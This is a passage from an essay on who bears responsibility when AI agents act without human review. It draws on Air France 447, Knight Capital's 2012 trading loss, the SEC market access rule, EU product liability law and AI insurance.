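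One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. The plane's angle then became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right response, but the warning started again whenever a pilot did it. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones. News reports still focused on the pilots.

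The pilots did make serious mistakes, and Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable. But Elish objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and leaves out the designers'. Blame does not always fall on the operator. When the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had assigned fault to the manufacturer. An organisation can protect its reviewers in a similar way by recording what each one saw and could have stopped.

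In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies that assume people can oversee algorithms reliably, and found that most of the evidence contradicts this assumption. Green argues that nominal oversight also helps agencies adopt bad systems, because the promise of oversight reassures a public that would otherwise reject them. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm's objectivity and precision, but told critics it was only a "second opinion" that staff had to review.

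In Detroit, police arrested an innocent man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed a bad investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers because they chose to put such a system into use.

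Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, provide evidence that any planned human oversight works, and get public approval before using it. This puts responsibility on the people who decide to deploy the algorithm. This process would be too slow for every new coding agent, but a company could require similar evidence before it lets an agent handle payments or customers' data.

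### A named person can still help those harmed

Someone harmed by an agent's action may not know which model took it, who configured the agent or where to complain. A named contact solves that practical problem. Crootof and colleagues cite a Connecticut law on electronic self-help, in which a company remotely disables a product, for example after a missed payment. The law requires the company to publish the name and number of a person who can process complaints.

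That contact needs access to the logs and the authority to reverse the action, pay compensation or pass the case to somebody who can. They don't need to have reviewed the action or to take the blame for it. Without that access and authority, the result may be what *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) calls a "transparency fallacy", in which an organisation explains a decision but gives nobody a real way to contest it.

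Handling complaints takes far less work than approving actions. If agents take 240,000 actions a day and one in 10,000 leads to a complaint, the organisation receives 24 complaints a day. One person who spends 20 minutes on each can handle them in eight hours. But people complain only about harm they notice, so a complaints contact can't replace audits.

### A rule for orders too fast to approve

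Stockbrokers had to deal with unreviewed actions long before AI agents. Their computers send orders to American exchanges much faster than anyone could approve them. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker with direct access to a market must:

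- reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits for a customer or for the broker itself
- reject orders that are outside sensible limits on price or size, or that appear to be duplicates
- keep these financial checks under its "direct and exclusive control"
- review the effectiveness of its checks at least once a year, following a written procedure, and promptly fix any problems
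- have its chief executive certify every year that the checks comply with the rule and that the review took place.

The rule lets a broker hand over control of some regulatory checks by contract, but only to a customer that is also a registered broker and is better placed to run them. The first broker remains responsible for the whole system. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes periodic testing of the checks as the basis for the chief executive's certificate.

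Under this arrangement, nobody has to read the orders, but it is always clear which firm must explain them. A similar rule for agents would make the company that uses an agent responsible for its spending cap, even if another company built the agent. Neither the agent nor its vendor could raise the cap.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a year after the market access rule began to apply, a fault in its order router nearly bankrupted it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to 2003, when Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the feature.

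In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg. A technician copied it to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check. When the market opened on 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server activated Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled.

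| | Figure |
|---|---|
| Customer orders affected | 212 |
| Trades that resulted | More than 4 million, in 154 stocks |
| Shares traded | More than 397 million |
| Time until Knight stopped the orders | About 45 minutes |
| Unwanted positions | About $3.5 billion bought and $3.15 billion sold short |
| Final loss | More than $460 million |

Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. From 8:01 that morning, the system sent them 97 emails that named the error, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff saw on a monitoring screen that large positions were building up. The screen did not show the limits, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

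Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions appeared, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. By the end, its unwanted positions were more than 3,000 times the limit. The SEC also suggests a simpler check that compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A program could have spotted that 212 orders had become thousands within seconds.

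### What the chief executive's certificate was worth

Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but should have certified that the controls did comply. The SEC found the certificate defective, but accepted that the wording was accidental and that the chief executive believed the controls complied. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements in support.

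Knight's initial assessment was a more serious problem than the certificate's wording, which would not have stopped the orders even if it had been correct. The assessment, which supported the certificate, largely listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Knight did not consider, then or in later reviews, what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also received an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after mistakenly using test data in live trading. It fixed that system but did not consider whether others could send wrong orders.

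Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, and agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant (SEC, 2013). One failure in the rule's early days does not show that certification is useless, and firms whose checks work do not appear in cases like this. The rule did give the SEC a clear basis for holding the firm responsible, and this was its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, and the risk of losing its own money had not led Knight to check the eighth server.

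A certificate for an agent system would be more useful if it included the results of tests in which someone deliberately caused a fault. For example, it could record that testers made the agent repeat a $200 payment and the cap stopped it after four payments, at a cost of $800. If a change of model or permissions could affect the result, the firm should repeat the test and sign the certificate again.

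### Comparing ways to carry responsibility

| Who is responsible | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The firm that uses the agent | It sets the permissions and can often undo the damage | It may be unable to find or fix a fault in the model |
| The developer | It can fix a fault for every customer | It does not know or control every use |
| A professional who signs off the system | A particular person can explain the limits | The person may take the blame without having had the power to refuse |
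| An insurer | It can pay when the firm cannot, and insist on tests | It can exclude or cap the losses that matter most |

These arrangements can work together. A firm might compensate a customer, recover part of the money from the developer and insure the rest.

The firm that uses the agent is the first candidate, since the person harmed usually deals with that firm. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares. According to the newsletter of TinyFish, a vendor of AI agents, the airline had argued that the chatbot was essentially a separate entity responsible for its own statements. The damages were trivial, but if the tribunal had accepted that argument, any firm could have avoided liability by automating.

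American law also leaves firms little room to blame the software for what an AI agent does. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every state has adopted, software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what it did. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Claimants may still have to prove that the firm was careless. If nobody reviewed the action, a court is likely to look at what limits the firm set on the agent, how it tested the agent and how it responded to earlier warnings.

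Developers are harder to hold liable. *Humans Outside the Loop* argues that contracts and existing rules on negligence and defective products distance developers from the harm and make victims less likely to recover any compensation. It proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it. Supporters of developer liability expect it to start a "race to the top" in safety, and Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* grants that they have a point. But developers have less incentive to improve safety if they can pass the cost of liability to their customers by contract.

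Professional sign-off makes a person responsible for the system's limits instead of for each action. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) defends this idea on philosophical grounds. In its example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. Over time, the meetings it declines cut a student off from supervision, though no single refusal looks wrong. The head could not have reviewed every message, but she can be asked whether the priorities she gave the agent protected what her role required, and whether she inspected its work often enough.

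Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability. She owes an explanation even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. The argument is persuasive when the person chose the limits and could have refused to use the agent. But an employee who must sign off a system they cannot change would become another moral crumple zone. Baum and colleagues recognise that the employer and the provider also have duties, and hold that nobody should deploy a high-risk agent that people cannot properly oversee.

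### The EU's new product liability law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes it easier to claim against developers. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person harmed by a defect normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

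The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data. However, only natural persons can claim, and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes and property used exclusively for those purposes. A person might have a claim if a defective agent destroyed their family photographs, but the company in the branch example would have none for its lost code and would depend mainly on its contract with the vendor.

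A harmful action does not prove that the product was defective, because an agent may work as its developer reasonably intended and still do damage if its user gave it permission to delete everything. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so claims that the user's firm was careless still depend mostly on national law.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Many ordinary business insurance policies were written without AI agents in mind but may still cover an agent's mistake if it causes a kind of loss they already insure. However, insurers have begun to add exclusions. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude harm arising from generative AI in their general liability policies, using standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for certain policies that applies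 to any actual or alleged use of AI. These exclusions are optional, so whether a firm is covered depends on its own policy.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy for losses caused by AI systems that perform worse than expected. It might therefore not cover losses from an agent that makes mistakes at its usual rate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also launched in 2025, combines insurance for agents with audits against a safety standard.

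Insurers can make firms more careful by requiring tests before offering cover and by making them pay the first part of each loss. Without such conditions, insurance can have the opposite effect, because a firm that pays only a premium has less reason to prevent harm.

The hardest losses to insure are those that hit many customers at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $5 million in a year. The insurer should expect to pay $50 million on average:

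1,000 × 0.01 × $5 million = $50 million

An insurer might cover 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $5 million because of an agent's actions. If the losses are independent, the chance that more than 20 firms claim in the same year is less than 1 in 500, so $100 million would nearly always be enough. But if all the firms use the same model and share a single fault that affects them together, there is a 1% chance that the insurer must pay $5 billion. The average yearly loss is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs 50 times as much money available in the second. Since many agents run on a few companies' models, insurers have a good reason to cap or exclude such losses.

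### Will checking remain expensive?

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, published in February 2026, the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue that the cost of work done by AI is falling faster than the cost of checking it. Murray explains in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that checking depends on people's time and experience, which are scarce. Firms therefore produce more than they can check, and competition pushes them to use the unchecked work anyway. The economists expect firms to profit if they can judge the risks and take responsibility for the results, a business Catalini calls "liability as a service".

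A firm might leave work unchecked if it would have to pay for only part of the resulting harm. Suppose a check costs $2 and prevents $6 of harm on average. The check is worth doing, but if the firm would pay for only a quarter of the harm, the check saves it just $1.50, so it makes more money by skipping the check. Liability for all the harm would remove this incentive, provided the harm is discovered and traced to the firm.

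Whether checking stays expensive depends on how fast the work grows. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, models the load on reviewers as the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs. If the load grows by a share g each year and review capacity stays the same, the load exceeds capacity after t years:

t = ln(capacity ÷ load at the start) ÷ ln(1 + g)

If the load grows 30% a year, doubling capacity delays the point at which the load exceeds it by only 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by 11.4 years. In OpenAI's snapshot, the AI reviewer reduced the requests that reached people from 720 to three, a factor of 240. By Naito's formula, that reduction gives a delay of about 21 years at 30% growth, or eight years if the number of requests doubles every year. If capacity also grows at a compound rate, the load overtakes it only if the load grows faster.

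Naito's formula has not been calibrated on real institutions, but some evidence supports the concern behind it. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The model applies to institutions that must accept work from outsiders and cannot check it mechanically, such as patent offices and courts. A company that runs its own agents can limit how much they do, so it has more control over how much it has to review.

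Some kinds of checking already take very little effort. A proof checker can verify even a very long proof in minutes, although people still have to decide what the proof should establish. An audit needs about the same number of samples whether the agents took ten million actions or a billion, so the effort per action falls as volume grows. Audits can therefore help to price common, modest losses.

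Catalini, Hui and Wu warn that using AI to check AI is a "tempting shortcut", and the evidence on correlated errors supports them. But for some tasks human checking is worse, since Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. The economists' argument is therefore strongest for work that needs scarce expertise and has no clear test of correctness.

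They also warn that fewer people may be able to check AI's work, because AI is taking over the entry-level work through which people learn to check. Murray reports their figure of a roughly 16% fall in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. Other economic changes may explain part of the fall, but the mechanism resembles Bainbridge's argument that people lose skills they no longer practise.

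The prediction that firms able to insure outcomes will profit is less certain. To set a good price, an insurer needs records of how often agents fail and what the failures cost. A firm with better records than its competitors could profit, but if everyone can measure the risk, competition should reduce that profit. One fault could still affect many customers, and only firms with a great deal of capital could cover the losses.

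### When liability is not enough

A firm can't pay more than it has, so the most it can lose limits how much liability influences its decisions:

expected cost to the firm = chance of harm × the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets

Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets uses an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but the expected cost to the firm is only $10,000. A precaution that removed the risk for $100,000 a year would save society far more than it cost, but the firm would lose money by paying for it. A law could require the firm to carry $1 billion of insurance. If an insurer would sell the policy, the premium would give the firm a reason to take the precaution.

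An automated system can quickly threaten a firm's survival. Knight's loss pushed the company to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight made more than half of the trades in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10%, so some other investors also received worse prices. If a firm fails after harming outsiders, those outsiders may have to share its remaining assets with its other creditors.

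Money is also a poor remedy for some harm, even when the firm can pay. Compensation can't make leaked medical records private again or bring back someone who has died. It may arrive years later, and only if the person harmed can identify the cause.

For such actions, the organisation needs safeguards in place before the agent acts. It can deny the agent permission, keep a copy that the agent cannot delete, or require approval from someone with the time and knowledge to judge the action. If none of these makes the risk acceptable, it should not give the agent the task.
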